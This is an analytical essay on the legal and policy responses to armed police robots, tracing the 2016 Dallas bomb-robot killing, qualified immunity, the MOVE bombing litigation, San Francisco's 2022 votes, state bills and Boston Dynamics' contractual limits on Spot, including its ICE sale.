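Courts apply these standards only if someone brings a case. A local prosecutor can charge an officer under state criminal law, usually through a grand jury. Federal prosecutors can also bring charges, but must prove that the officer wilfully violated someone's rights. Prosecution seldom gives other officers much guidance. In the *Garner* case, a police review board and a grand jury both looked at the shooting and took no action. The Dallas case also ended without charges.

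The other main route is a lawsuit under Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. Garner's father used it to sue Hymon, the police department and the city of Memphis. A plaintiff who sues a city has to show that the violation came from the city's own policy or custom, not just that the city employed the officer.

Individual officers have a further defence called qualified immunity, which protects them unless earlier law clearly forbade what they did. Hymon, the officer in the leading case on deadly force, was immune because he had relied in good faith on the Tennessee statute, although the Supreme Court eventually held that the shooting was unconstitutional. The Eastern District of Pennsylvania said in *In re City of Philadelphia Litigation* (1994) that immunity is meant to let officials do their work without constantly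 worrying about being sued. It protects them from trial as well as from paying damages, so they can appeal immediately if a judge refuses it.

A judge considering immunity must ask whether the officer violated a constitutional right and whether that right was clearly established in similar circumstances. When the Supreme Court decided *Scott v. Harris*, judges had to answer the constitutional question first, so that even a case the officer won could clarify the law for later cases. Justice Stephen Breyer complained in *Scott* that this requirement wasted effort and produced confusing rulings. In *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), the Court made the order optional, so judges may now grant immunity without deciding whether the officer acted lawfully.

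### The MOVE bombing

The nearest precedent for Dallas is from Philadelphia, where police dropped explosives on an occupied house on 13 May 1985, less than seven weeks after the decision in *Garner*. The house belonged to a member of MOVE, a radical group that had fortified it and built a bunker on the roof. MOVE members had threatened to kill police officers, and one officer had died in a gunfight with the group in 1978. The Third Circuit's *In re City of Philadelphia Litigation* (1995) sets out what happened. The police evacuated the neighbours, announced that they had arrest warrants for four people and gave them 15 minutes to surrender. When nobody came out, they fired tear gas. Someone in the house shot at them, and the gun battle lasted at least an hour and a half. Officers next door tried and failed to blast holes in the walls to let in more tear gas. As they withdrew, they heard children's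 voices from the basement.

That afternoon, city officials weighed their options much as the Dallas SWAT team did 31 years later. They considered removing the bunker with a crane or attacking the house, but thought both too dangerous. They decided against waiting until morning because the officers were exhausted, the area would be hard to secure in the dark, and MOVE members might escape through tunnels they were rumoured to have dug. A police lieutenant then dropped a bag of explosives from a helicopter to destroy the bunker and open a hole in the roof. The explosives seem to have missed the bunker, but they started a fire. The police and fire commissioners agreed to let the roof burn to destroy the bunker, and then lost control of the fire. Eleven people died, five of them children, and 61 houses burned down.

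Ramona Africa, the only adult survivor, and relatives of two of the dead sued under Section 1983. *In re City of Philadelphia Litig* (1993), from the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, summarises a magistrate judge's recommendation to deny the officials immunity before trial. The magistrate judge reasoned that immunity depended on the same question as the case itself, which was whether the force was reasonable. The trial judge, Louis Pollak, instead gave immunity to the mayor and to the officers who built and dropped the device. In March 1995, two of the three judges on a Third Circuit panel extended it to the officials who had let the fire burn. They held that none of these people had violated a clearly established right.

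The three appeal judges also disagreed about deadly force. The police bomb had led to eleven deaths, but there was no majority for the view that dropping it was deadly force. Judge Greenberg concluded that dropping the explosive and letting the fire burn was not deadly force of the kind that *Garner* governs. Judge Scirica thought it might have been deadly force, but considered the confrontation too different from the one in *Garner*. Judge Lewis thought that *Garner* applied. In the ruling, also published as *Africa v. City of Philadelphia*, he argues that blasting a bunker off the roof would have been deadly force even if no fire had followed.

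In January 1994, Pollak cleared the city itself of liability for the decision to drop the device. The Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *In re City of Philadelphia Litigation* (1995) records the plaintiffs' request that he revise that order. Scirica and Lewis, however, refused to end the case against the city, and in 1996 a jury found that it had used excessive force and awarded $1.5 million to Africa and the relatives. Parts of the litigation were still going on in September 1998, when the Third Circuit's *In re City of Philadelphia Litigation* (1998) dealt with another appeal.

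The Dallas explosion is the clearer case of deadly force, since the officers meant it to kill. It is also much easier to justify, because they aimed at one gunman, while the police in Philadelphia bombed a house after hearing children inside. Rulings by the Third and Ninth Circuits do not bind courts in Texas.

### New tools and missing precedents

The MOVE litigation shows a weakness in relying on existing law. Suppose an officer kills someone with a new kind of machine in doubtful circumstances, and the family sues. The judge grants immunity because no earlier case was similar enough to give the officer fair warning. The judge can do this without deciding whether the killing was lawful, which leaves the next officer with such a machine no clearer guidance. The problem is worse for unusual weapons, because judges make these rules case by case and few cases involve such weapons. No court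 is known to have ruled on the Dallas killing.

Defenders of existing law can reply that the precedents concern the threat a suspect poses, not the tool police use. Since *Garner*, officers have had clear notice that they may not kill a suspect who endangers nobody, and it would be strange to excuse one because he used a robot. Judges sometimes apply precedents broadly. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2024 that an officer should have known from an earlier case, about a man who had not attacked or threatened anyone, not to use deadly force on a man who would not drop a knife. If a bomb robot is legally the same as a sniper, then cases about snipers also give officers notice about robots.

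This reply works for the most obvious abuses, but judges sometimes distinguish cases by the kind of force used. In *Scott v. Harris* the majority set aside the conditions in *Garner* partly because bumping a car is "not much like" shooting a person, and Scirica thought *Garner* too different from the MOVE siege. Police are also more likely to use an armed robot in a siege, against an armed person who is not shooting at that moment, than against someone harmless. Few precedents cover such sieges, and the officer would probably get immunity.

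Cities cannot claim qualified immunity, so a suit against a city can lead to a ruling even when the officers are immune. The verdict against Philadelphia supports this, though it came 11 years after the bombing. In Dallas, the police chief had approved the plan in advance, which would have helped a plaintiff. A court would still have had to decide whether his approval counted as the city's policy.

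It is also fair to blame immunity rather than the test for deadly force. A legislature could narrow immunity for all police violence without writing a special rule for robots. That would help many more people than a rule for robots would, since police kill far more often with guns.

Calo's worry about routine stops is harder to answer. Courts judge a killing after it has happened, and the case law on force offers little guidance on whether a department should put a weapon on a patrol robot. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari are open to extending the law on officers' conduct to robots, but think robots equipped to use force will require "a systematic rethinking around use-of-force rules". Even Van Brocklin, who rejects the complaint that bomb robots are too militaristic, expects police to need more training and rules of engagement.

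Some legislatures have responded with bans, but police departments can also write their own restrictions, which can influence the courts. In *Garner*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited a survey in which 86.8 per cent of department and city policies explicitly did not allow officers to use deadly force against a suspect merely because the crime was a felony. The justices took this as evidence that police could do their work without shooting unarmed people who ran away. If most departments limited armed robots to sieges like the one in Dallas, a court could treat their policies as similar evidence when judging a department that went further.

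## The view that statutes should ban armed police robots

Some critics want elected officials to ban armed police robots by law, because a police department that limits them to sieges can drop that limit whenever it likes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has campaigned for a ban since 2021. It wants the ban to cover drones and ground robots, whether or not a person steers them, and both lethal and less-lethal weapons. It would make no exception, even for a gunman like the one in Dallas.

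Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) urged officials around the world to consider copying a New York City bill against armed police robots. The libertarian Cato Institute has backed part of the idea, recommending that lawmakers ban weapons on police drones.

### Why campaigners want rules before purchases

EFF's main argument is about "mission creep", the tendency of police equipment to spread from emergencies to everyday work. One of its examples is the cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a phone mast in order to locate phones. Engineers developed it for foreign battlefields. American police adopted it in the name of fighting terrorism, but later used one to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food. EFF adds that taking a technology away from the police is far harder than stopping them from buying it, so legislatures should act before they buy it.

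These examples involve surveillance, which is easy to repeat and which few people notice. Killing someone with a bomb leads to a grand jury and worldwide news coverage. After the San Francisco debate of 2022, the ACLU of San Diego still described the Dallas killing as the only time a robot had used deadly force in the United States. There is little evidence so far that lethal police robots become routine after one department uses one.

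The evidence of mission creep is better for less-lethal weapons. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, defended police robots by saying that departments "sometimes use" them to drive armed, barricaded suspects into the open with less-lethal force. Some departments already seem to accept robots that carry gas as a tool, roughly as EFF would have predicted.

The number of police drones is also growing fast. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies had received federal waivers to start programmes that send a drone to emergency calls, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration sped up the process in April 2025 and, Techdirt reports, issued more waivers in the next ten months than in the previous seven years. An agency with a waiver may not have started flying,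 and these programmes are for surveillance, but a department that already has drones and trained pilots needs only a weapon to arm them.

EFF returned to the subject in June 2026, partly because Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, had backed away from restricting armed military use of its products. Campus Guardian Angel was also planning to try out drones in Georgia and Florida schools that autumn. The drones would distract a shooter, crash into him and shoot irritants at him. EFF objected that the demonstrations used stationary mannequins in controlled conditions, and that a gunman shooting at a small drone might hit people fleeing behind it.

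EFF's demands that June were fairly specific:

- The rules should cover both drones and ground robots.
- They should forbid any bodily harm, including harm from pepper spray, rubber bullets, stun guns and deliberate collisions.
- Cities and states should not buy weaponized machines.
- Police should not be free to hurt people with multi-purpose machines either.

The last demand matters most for repurposing. A ban on buying weaponized robots would not have applied to the Dallas police, who had bought or received an ordinary bomb-disposal robot.

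### San Francisco's two votes in 2022

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, its city council, had to vote on lethal robots because of a disclosure law. Assembly Bill 481, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2021, requires every police force in California to list its military-style equipment and write a policy on its use. The elected local authority must then accept or reject the policy at a public hearing, and review it every year. The law counts remotely piloted ground and aerial vehicles as military equipment, even if they are unarmed.

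The city's police had 17 ground robots, 12 of which worked. They used them to inspect possible bombs and look into dangerous places, and had never attacked anyone with one, according to Mission Local (2022). (Mission Local also says that one of them, the Remotec F5A, was the model used in Dallas, which was in fact a Mark V-A1.)

The department's first draft did not mention the use of robots as force. Supervisor Aaron Peskin, who chaired the committee reviewing it, added a sentence barring the police from using robots as force against anyone. The police crossed it out, Mission Local reported. Their replacement allowed them to kill with a robot when someone's life was in imminent danger and the risk outweighed any other force option they had. Peskin accepted this because the department had persuaded him that lethal force might sometimes be the only option, and the committee approved the draft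 unanimously.

The draft probably gave the police less new power than the headlines suggested. San Francisco had neither authorised nor prohibited force by robot, so the police could already have tried what the Dallas police did and relied on the ordinary law of deadly force. On paper, the draft restricted them, because it directed them to weigh their other options, which the federal constitution does not strictly require.

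Opponents still had good reasons to object. With written permission, a department can plan and train for what was once a desperate improvisation. The same passage let officers take robots to arrests, searches under warrant and "critical incidents". EFF (2022) pointed out that police could therefore bring an armed robot to every arrest, even if they could kill with it only in an emergency.

The supervisors debated the policy for more than two hours on 29 November. KQED reported that they amended it so that officers would first have to try other force or de-escalation and conclude that these would not subdue the suspect. Only a few senior officers could authorise the lethal use of a robot. The board then approved the policy by eight votes to three.

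Police chief William Scott called lethal robots a last resort at a time when mass violence was becoming more common. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) ruled out plans to fit them with guns. It said a robot might instead carry an explosive to break into a building where an armed person was hiding, and to incapacitate or disorient that person.

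Supervisor Rafael Mandelman, who supported the policy, was troubled by rhetoric that portrayed the police as untrustworthy, and thought it hurt progressives politically. Connie Chan said that state law required the board to approve the use of the equipment. This argument was weak, because the law, AB 481, required the board to decide but allowed it to reject any particular use.

Supervisor Dean Preston found it shocking to discuss killing by robot two years after the national protests over police violence. The public defender's office asked the board to restore Peskin's original sentence. In a letter published by 48 Hills, opponents saw no reason to think that police would overuse explosive robots any less than other deadly force. Campaigners also cited the department's record. Between 2013 and 2021, its officers were 9.7 times more likely to kill Black people than white people, according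 to the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate*, an account by the American Friends Service Committee. The committee, a Quaker organisation, had lobbied the board for months.

The board must vote twice to pass a city law, and its first vote made news around the world. Protesters, including the three supervisors who had voted no, gathered outside City Hall on 5 December. The next day, five supervisors switched sides and the board banned lethal robots. Some officials complained that nothing of substance had changed in a week. The arguments were indeed much the same, but far more voters were now paying attention.

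Reports of the second vote seem to conflict. EFF reports it as 8–3, while *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022), an Associated Press story in Fortune, calls it unanimous. There were probably two votes that day, an 8–3 vote to add the ban and a unanimous vote on the whole equipment policy, including the ban.

The board also sent the question back to committee, so it could have allowed lethal robots later, but it has not. The policy that took effect on 22 January 2023 contains the sentence "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option", and the version of the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* that the department posted in 2026 still includes it. In 2025 the only robots the police used outside training were Throwbots, small camera robots that an officer can throw into a room. The San Francisco Police Department's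 *AB481 Annual Report 2025* records seven such uses and no injuries.

The ban is much narrower than the sentence Peskin first proposed, because it doesn't cover less-lethal force. It may also allow some explosives. In its 2022 statement, the department classed the charge it had in mind as "intermediate" force unless it caused serious injury or death. A future chief could argue that a charge meant only to disorient someone is not a deadly force option. That reading would be strained after such a public reversal, but clearer wording would have ruled it out.

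Oakland had a similar argument a few weeks earlier. Its police wanted the option to arm a robot with a shotgun, but dropped the idea after public opposition and chose pepper spray instead. Elsewhere in California, AB 481 has led to less debate. Jennifer Tu of the American Friends Service Committee told Mission Local that most departments' policies seemed not to mention robots, and her organisation found that elected officials rarely limit police powers unless residents push them to. San Francisco's first draft would probably have passed with little debate if Peskin had not added his sentence.

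### What the other rules cover

A San Francisco policy binds one police department. State and federal rules reach further, but most of them have large gaps.

In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, published by EFF on 30 November, Guariglia (2026) wrote that lawmakers and residents were realizing that no laws protected them from armed police drones and robots. This is an overstatement, because Section 363 of the federal aviation law of 2018 forbids anyone to fly a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without the FAA's permission, with no exception for police. Violators face a civil penalty of up to $25,000. A dangerous weapon is defined as one that is used to cause death or serious injury, or could readily do so. But the FAA can give permission, milder weapons may fall outside the definition, and the section does not cover ground robots. The FAA also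 generally has no authority over flights inside buildings, where a drone responding to a school shooting would do much of its flying.

North Dakota's 2015 drone law began as a bill banning all weapons on police drones. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, a lobbyist friendly to the police and the drone industry got the wording changed at the last minute to allow less-lethal weapons. That left police free under state law to use drones with stun guns, tear gas or rubber bullets. The Conversation's *Armed police drones* suggested that force from the air might replace some police shootings, which had killed 779 people in the United States so far that year. That would happen only if officers used the drones in place of guns, and they might also use them where they would otherwise have kept talking.

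California came close to a much broader ban. AB 2681, by Assemblywoman Akilah Weber, would have made it an offence to make, modify, sell or operate an armed robot or drone, and it deliberately made no exception for police. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He supported restrictions on drones in general but wanted police to keep the option of less-lethal robots. Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024) observed that his reasoning repeated the police lobby's almost word for word. His example about barricaded suspects supports an exception for gas, but it does not explain why police should also be able to arm robots with explosives or guns.

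New York's Responsible Robotics Act would ban people from arming robots and drones with firearms, stun guns, chemical agents, lasers or explosives, and from selling or operating armed ones, with penalties of $25,000 to $100,000. Police and defence contractors would get exceptions. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* also describes a Montana bill that would bar everyone, including police, from arming robots, and a Rhode Island bill that would stop police from acquiring robot dogs and drones, even unarmed ones. None of the three bills had passed when the article appeared in March 2025.

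The state bill that has advanced furthest is H 5444 in Massachusetts, which passed the House of Representatives in 2026 by 155 votes to one. It would ban anyone from making, selling, possessing or operating an armed robotic device, and from using a robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain people. Offenders would go to prison for 18 months to five years. The armed forces and some defence contractors would be exempt, and the attorney general could grant waivers for research, education or entertainment. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reports that police could still use armed robots for bomb disposal or against imminent threats.

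| Rule | Status | Effect on police | Weapons | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota drone law | Enacted 2015 | Applies to police | Lethal only | Drones |
| Federal section 363 | Enacted 2018 | No police exception, but the FAA can give permission | Able to kill or seriously injure | Drones |
| San Francisco policy | In force since 2023 | Applies to police | Deadly force only | Ground robots |
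| California AB 2681 | Vetoed 2024 | No police exception | Any weapon | Both |
| New York S3133 | In a Senate committee in 2025; no later vote known | Police exceptions | Lethal and less-lethal | Both |
| Massachusetts H 5444 | Passed House 2026; no Senate vote known | Exceptions for bombs and imminent threats | Lethal and less-lethal | Both |

The New York and Massachusetts bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current legislative sessions end around the turn of the year. Their sponsors would then have to file them again.

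Both bills are aimed mainly at civilians. The chairman who introduced the Massachusetts bill on the House floor cited a man arrested in Tennessee while preparing to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb, and a teenager who had planned to blow up a drone at a pride parade in Phoenix. These are serious dangers, but bombing people or power stations is already a crime, and a ban with a broad exemption for police would not have stopped the Dallas killing.

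### Was the Dallas robot armed?

A law against armed robots has to define "armed". This is easy for a robot dog with a rifle bolted to its back but harder for a bomb-disposal robot. The New York City bill that Human Rights Watch recommended is a good test because its drafters tried to deal with this problem. Wood's *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill* explains that the bill was only fifteen lines long and had two parts. The first would have stopped the city's police from authorising the use of a robot "armed with any weapon", and the second would have banned using a robot in any way substantially likely to cause death.

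On the morning of 7 July 2016, the Dallas robot was not armed. It was made for bomb disposal, and *Policing Police Robots* notes that nobody had designed it to harm people. The city could have bought it, stored it and trained officers on it without breaking either part of the bill.

The first part probably applied once the officers attached the explosive to kill Johnson. A lawyer could object that the robot was only carrying a charge, as bomb robots do, and was no more "armed" than a van delivering ammunition. That objection is weak because the officers set off the charge while the robot still held it. It would have been stronger if they had used the robot to leave the bomb beside Johnson and backed the robot away before the explosion. The second part of the bill covers both cases, and would also cover an officer who used an unarmed robot to push someone off a roof, because it depends on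 how the police use a robot rather than on whether the robot counts as armed.

The New York bill never became law. A year later, San Francisco became the first city to change its policy to ban killing by robot, according to EFF.

The effect of a ban on armed police robots can depend on whether bomb-disposal tools count as weapons. San Francisco's police department states in its equipment policy that it has no weaponized vehicles of any kind. The same policy lists two disrupters, which attach to a robot and use a shotgun shell to blast water at a suspected bomb. Oakland's police acknowledged in 2022 that they could load the same kind of device with live rounds. The San Francisco department can reasonably regard a disrupter as a tool, since its officers use it on packages, but turning it into a gun would take little more than a different shell. A statute that counted disrupters as weapons would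 need an exception for bomb squads. Otherwise, the robot would be legal until someone changed the shell.

A legislature could avoid the problem by listing what police may do with robots and forbidding everything else. The Policing Project's *Accountability*, part of a proposed framework from a policing centre at New York University, recommends that regulations specify the permitted uses "with particularity". San Francisco's policy already has such a list, but it includes "criminal apprehensions" and "exigent circumstances", which could cover almost anything. A useful list would need to be much narrower, and police would then need permission for harmless new uses too. Rhode Island's bill would go further and ban police from having robot dogs and drones at all, so they could not use them for search and rescue.

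The New York City bill would not have affected the police department's unarmed robot dog. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, warned in Fussell's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots* that military drones also began as reconnaissance tools. Unlike a ban on buying armed robots, a ban on dangerous uses would still apply if police later armed the dog.

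### The case for an emergency exception

Police who argue for an exception point first to Dallas, where a complete ban would have forced officers to keep waiting or expose themselves to the gunman. San Francisco's police wanted to keep a lethal option for such an emergency, with approval from one of three senior commanders. A robot can also give officers more time, since they don't have to shoot first to protect themselves.

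Opponents reply that such emergencies are rare and that police would also use an exception in other cases. The ACLU accepts that "weaponized robots might save the day" in some imaginable cases, but thinks the potential for abuse is much greater. According to the American Friends Service Committee, San Francisco's police cited the 2017 Las Vegas massacre, in which a man shot into a concert crowd from a hotel, but questioning made it clear that a lethal robot would not have been a safe or effective response. The committee also objected that naming the commanders who may approve a killing does little to define when they should.

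The wording of its exceptions can determine whether a ban has any effect. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, an earlier version of the state's bill exempted police who were disposing of explosives. The version that passed the House also makes an exception for imminent threats. If that includes threats from people, the Dallas killing would probably qualify, and the law would add little to the existing rules on deadly force. New York's exception may be narrower. As Popular Science describes it, officials could use an armed robot to dispose of explosives or for the "destruction of property" when they see an imminent threat to human life. Read literally, this would let police use a robot to blow open a door but not to kill someone.

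The choice between a flat ban and a ban with an exception depends partly on how often situations like the one in Dallas will arise. If they arise once a decade, a flat ban will seldom lead to an officer's death, but it will also prevent few killings unless armed robots would otherwise spread. The evidence that they would spread is weak for robots with lethal weapons and stronger for those with gas or other less-lethal weapons. San Francisco banned lethal weapons on robots but not less-lethal ones, which is the reverse of what this evidence would suggest.

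A legislature could also forbid police to buy armed robots or keep weapons ready for them, and apply the ordinary law on deadly force when officers genuinely improvise one. This would have allowed the Dallas killing while making it hard to send armed robots on routine calls. Its weakness is that officers could not prepare, so they would be handling explosives near people with a method they had never practised.

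## The view that robot makers should restrict use in their sale terms

Without waiting for a legislature, robot makers can turn away customers who want to arm a robot and make everyone else promise in the sales contract not to do it. Such promises can bind police forces that lawmakers have exempted and customers in countries with no law on the subject.

The leading example is Boston Dynamics, maker of Spot, a four-legged robot the size of a German shepherd. About 2,000 Spots were in use worldwide by late 2025. Most of the company's customers are industrial, but *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) reports that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the US and Canada also use the robot.

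### The open letter of 2022

In 2022 several people posted videos of guns strapped to robots that anyone could buy. Six companies responded that October with an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. Boston Dynamics organised it, and Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics also signed. Some of the robots in the videos came from the signatories, according to *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022).

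The companies argued that arming these robots creates new dangers, because the robots are widely available and can get into places where people live and work. They also feared that armed robots would damage public trust in the whole technology. The second reason is partly commercial, which probably makes the pledge more reliable for now. A company that sells mainly to factories and power utilities has more to lose from a frightening video than it could gain by arming police robots. That could change if armies and police forces became its main customers.

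Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* reproduces the letter in full. The signatories promised not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to support anyone else who did. They also made two much looser promises, to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

The companies admitted that their own commitment was not enough. They asked policymakers to work with them to promote safe use and prohibit misuse, and the rest of the industry to make similar pledges. They did not propose wording for a law or say whether one should apply to the police.

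The signatories made an exception for states, writing that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. This most naturally means that they accepted missiles and police rifles but would still object to an armed Spot. A police force could argue, however, that a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge was an existing technology by 2022, since Dallas had used one six years earlier. The maker of the Dallas robot was not among the signatories.

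### What buyers of Spot agree to

An open letter does not bind customers, so the details are in the sales contract. Boston Dynamics pointed out in *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* that its contracts had banned armed use before the letter. The version of its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* discussed here is 1.24, dated 11 December 2025.

Under clause 5.2, a buyer may not intentionally use Spot "to harm or intimidate any person or animal", use it as a weapon or to enable one, or use it for any illegal or "ultra-hazardous" purpose. The clause also forbids altering the robot, so drilling into it to fit a gun mount might itself break the terms. The only penalty in clause 5.2 is the loss of the warranty, but in clause 8.2 buyers promise to avoid everything it forbids, which makes a violation a breach of contract. In clause 8.4 they also agree to follow the company's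 ethical principles.

These terms are stricter than San Francisco's policy, which rules out only deadly force. Using a Spot to pepper-spray someone would presumably count as harm. The terms also make no exception for emergencies, so a police force that used Spot to kill someone, as Dallas did with its bomb robot, would break the contract even if the killing was lawful.

The ban on intimidation is harder to apply. In 2024 the Massachusetts State Police sent a Spot after a man in Hyannis who had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. The robot cornered him, and the police then used tear gas to arrest him. Its operator, John Ragosa, told Kelly that the man "was stunned, thinking 'What is this dog?'" Cornering a man with a robot looks a lot like intimidating him, but few people would call this misuse, and there is no sign that Boston Dynamics objected. If the ban does not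 cover a case like this, it may not restrict police work very much.

Clause 8.5 places extra duties on American police forces. They must adopt a policy on how they will use Spot and publish its provisions before the first robot arrives. The policy should address privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weaponization, but the clause sets no minimum standard for any of them. The police must also enrol in a course on operating the robot safely.

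If a forbidden use injures someone who then sues Boston Dynamics, clause 9.2 requires the customer to cover the cost, except to the extent that the company's own negligence or misconduct was to blame. Clause 10 normally stops either side from claiming indirect losses from the other, but clause 10.3 removes that protection from a customer who breaks the acceptable-use rules. Boston Dynamics could therefore try to recover the business it lost after a notorious killing, although the amount would be hard to prove.

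Boston Dynamics' strongest remedy, in clause 11.1 of its sale terms, is to disable the robot. A buyer owns Spot but only licenses the software that runs it. If the buyer intentionally uses Spot to harm or intimidate someone, as a weapon, or to enable a weapon, the licence ends automatically and the company "may disable some or all Product functionality". When Spot first went on sale in 2020, a company representative described a slower process, NDTV reported. Boston Dynamics could cancel the warranty, refuse repairs and decline to renew the licence, and the robot would eventually stop working.

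The company can use this power only if it knows about the misuse. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, the robot sends performance data to the company only when the equipment is online, and the owner can turn this off. More detailed service logs require the owner's permission. A police force could probably conceal how it used its robot by keeping it offline. It is unclear whether the company could disable a robot that never connects to the internet.

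A bigger weakness is that the maker can enforce its terms only after a buyer has broken them. If the Dallas police had used a Spot to kill Micah Johnson, Boston Dynamics could have disabled it the next morning, but Johnson would already have been dead. The police chief would hardly have changed his mind to avoid losing a robot that costs about $100,000. The threat is more likely to deter a department that wants to use robots this way regularly, because it would need repairs, software and replacements from the maker.

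### Resale and the limits of patent law

Spot's terms do not generally forbid resale. Academic buyers who received a discount must repay it or wait two years before selling a robot outside academia. Under clause 15.9, anyone who resells a Spot for ultra-hazardous use must cover any resulting legal claims against Boston Dynamics. But no clause requires sellers to make the next owner accept the ban on weapons.

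A contract normally binds only the people who agree to it, but a patent owner can sue anyone who uses the invention without permission, including people it has never dealt with. If a maker could attach a "no weapons" condition to its patents, it could enforce that condition against every later owner of the robot.

The US Supreme Court held in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) that a company uses up its patent rights in an item by selling it, whatever conditions it attaches to the sale. Lexmark, a printer company, sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them only once and not to pass the empties to anyone else. Impression Products acquired used cartridges that other firms had refilled, and resold them. Lexmark sued it for patent infringement and lost. Lexmark could still try to enforce its contracts against its own customers, but Impression had not signed one.

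By the same reasoning, someone who buys a second-hand Spot and puts a rifle on it does not infringe Boston Dynamics' patents by using the robot. The company has two other ways to keep some control. One is to lease the robot instead of selling it, because the ruling in *Lexmark* depends on a sale. The company leased more than 150 Spots in a pilot project before it began selling them, and it still offers leases under its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025). An owner who leases out a machine can usually demand it back if the customer breaks the agreement.

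Boston Dynamics can also restrict second-hand owners through the robot's software. Clause 11.2 of the sale terms forbids buyers to transfer the software, so a second-hand owner needs the company's permission to run the robot lawfully. Copyright law therefore gives the company some power that patent law does not over people who never agreed to its terms. The company still has to find those people, and a software licence is unlikely to deter someone who plans to shoot people with a robot.

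### A paintball gun, flash-bangs and an immigration agency

The first public test of Spot's terms came in February 2021. MSCHF, an art collective in Brooklyn, mounted a paintball gun on a Spot and invited people to take turns driving and firing it over the internet in a mock art gallery. Boston Dynamics condemned the project before it began. MSCHF said the company also offered it two more robots for free if it removed the gun. Boston Dynamics did not stop the show, though it knew who had the robot and what they planned to do with it. Nobody was in danger, and the company may have decided that disabling the robot would only bring the artists more attention.

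Refusing a sale has worked better than restricting use in its terms. In 2026 Boston Dynamics planned to sell Spot robots to a firm that supplies police departments. Semafor's *Worker backlash over flash bang grenades sank Boston Dynamics robot deal* describes a plan to equip the robots with flash-bangs, grenades that stun people with light and noise. The company's spokesperson said the deal's terms barred use against protests and limited the device to situations involving hostages or armed or barricaded suspects. According to a former employee, the company's ethics committee had approved the sale because it could make such situations safer for officers.

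Other employees did not trust the restrictions, arguing that Boston Dynamics could not control when the police would use the robot. One cited a police raid about ten years earlier in which a flash-bang had badly injured a toddler. After several employees objected at a company-wide meeting, Boston Dynamics withdrew, explaining that the deal risked "undermining our anti-weaponization pledge". The pledge affected the outcome only after staff disagreed with the committee responsible for applying it.

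A few months later the company faced a harder case, which involved no weapon. On 27 August 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants, published a plan to spend $1 million to $2 million on Spot robots. The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026) noted that the plan was a forecast, not a contract, and that the stated purposes were inspection, "situational awareness" and hazard assessment.

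Boston Dynamics responded that its terms strictly prohibit any attempt to weaponize its robots. When WBUR, a Boston radio station, asked what would happen if a customer broke those terms or the company's ethical principles, the company did not answer, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass*. The silence is odd because, although the principles promise only "appropriate measures" against harmful use, clause 11.1 contains a fairly specific answer. Perhaps the company did not want to threaten a federal customer in public, but other customers might reasonably wonder whether it would ever use the clause.

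The plan became a contract on 25 September. Wriston and Chapin (2026), in *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company*, found a purchase order for $1,304,296 in federal records. The seller, RADeCO, is a distributor that adapts Spot for detecting explosives and for chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. The order covers four robots, according to International Business Times' *Hundreds of Boston Dynamics Workers Petition to Halt $1.3 Million Spot Robot* (2026). That is about $326,000 per robot, including accessories. Terpstra (2026), in *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'*, reported that ICE intends to use them to search dangerous places such as tunnels under the Mexican border.

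ICE bought the robots from a distributor, RADeCO, so the agency itself may not have accepted Spot's terms. The terms apply to the customer named on Boston Dynamics' sales order, which may have been RADeCO. Amanda McMaster, then Boston Dynamics' interim chief executive, told employees that customers must obey the ban on weapons, harm and intimidation, so RADeCO may have passed the terms on to ICE. Neither company is known to have published the agreement. It is also unclear whether ICE has published the policy that Boston Dynamics requires of law enforcement users.

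McMaster was replying to a petition from nearly 300 of the company's roughly 1,500 employees, who had asked it in early September to cancel the deal. They objected mainly to the customer, writing that they could not be proud of their work if an agency that "brutalizes civilians" used it. McMaster stood by the sale and asked the employees to accept the decision even if they disagreed. Standing by the sale is consistent with the company's earlier withdrawal from the flash-bang deal, because the open letter is about arming robots and does not rule out any particular buyer.

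Boston Dynamics also denied that the robots would support detentions or deportations. ICE likewise said that its investigators would be the main users, in cases of cross-border crime. But the purchase order is for the agency's Office of Firearms and Tactical Programs. When FedScoop asked about the plan for its article *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*, an ICE spokesperson spoke of giving officers the equipment to "safely arrest and remove criminal illegal aliens". That general remark about equipment does not prove the company wrong. However, Spot's standard terms do not forbid using the robot in a lawful immigration arrest, as long as nobody uses it to harm or intimidate. Unless ICE agreed to stricter terms, the company's assurance is only a prediction of what the agency will do.

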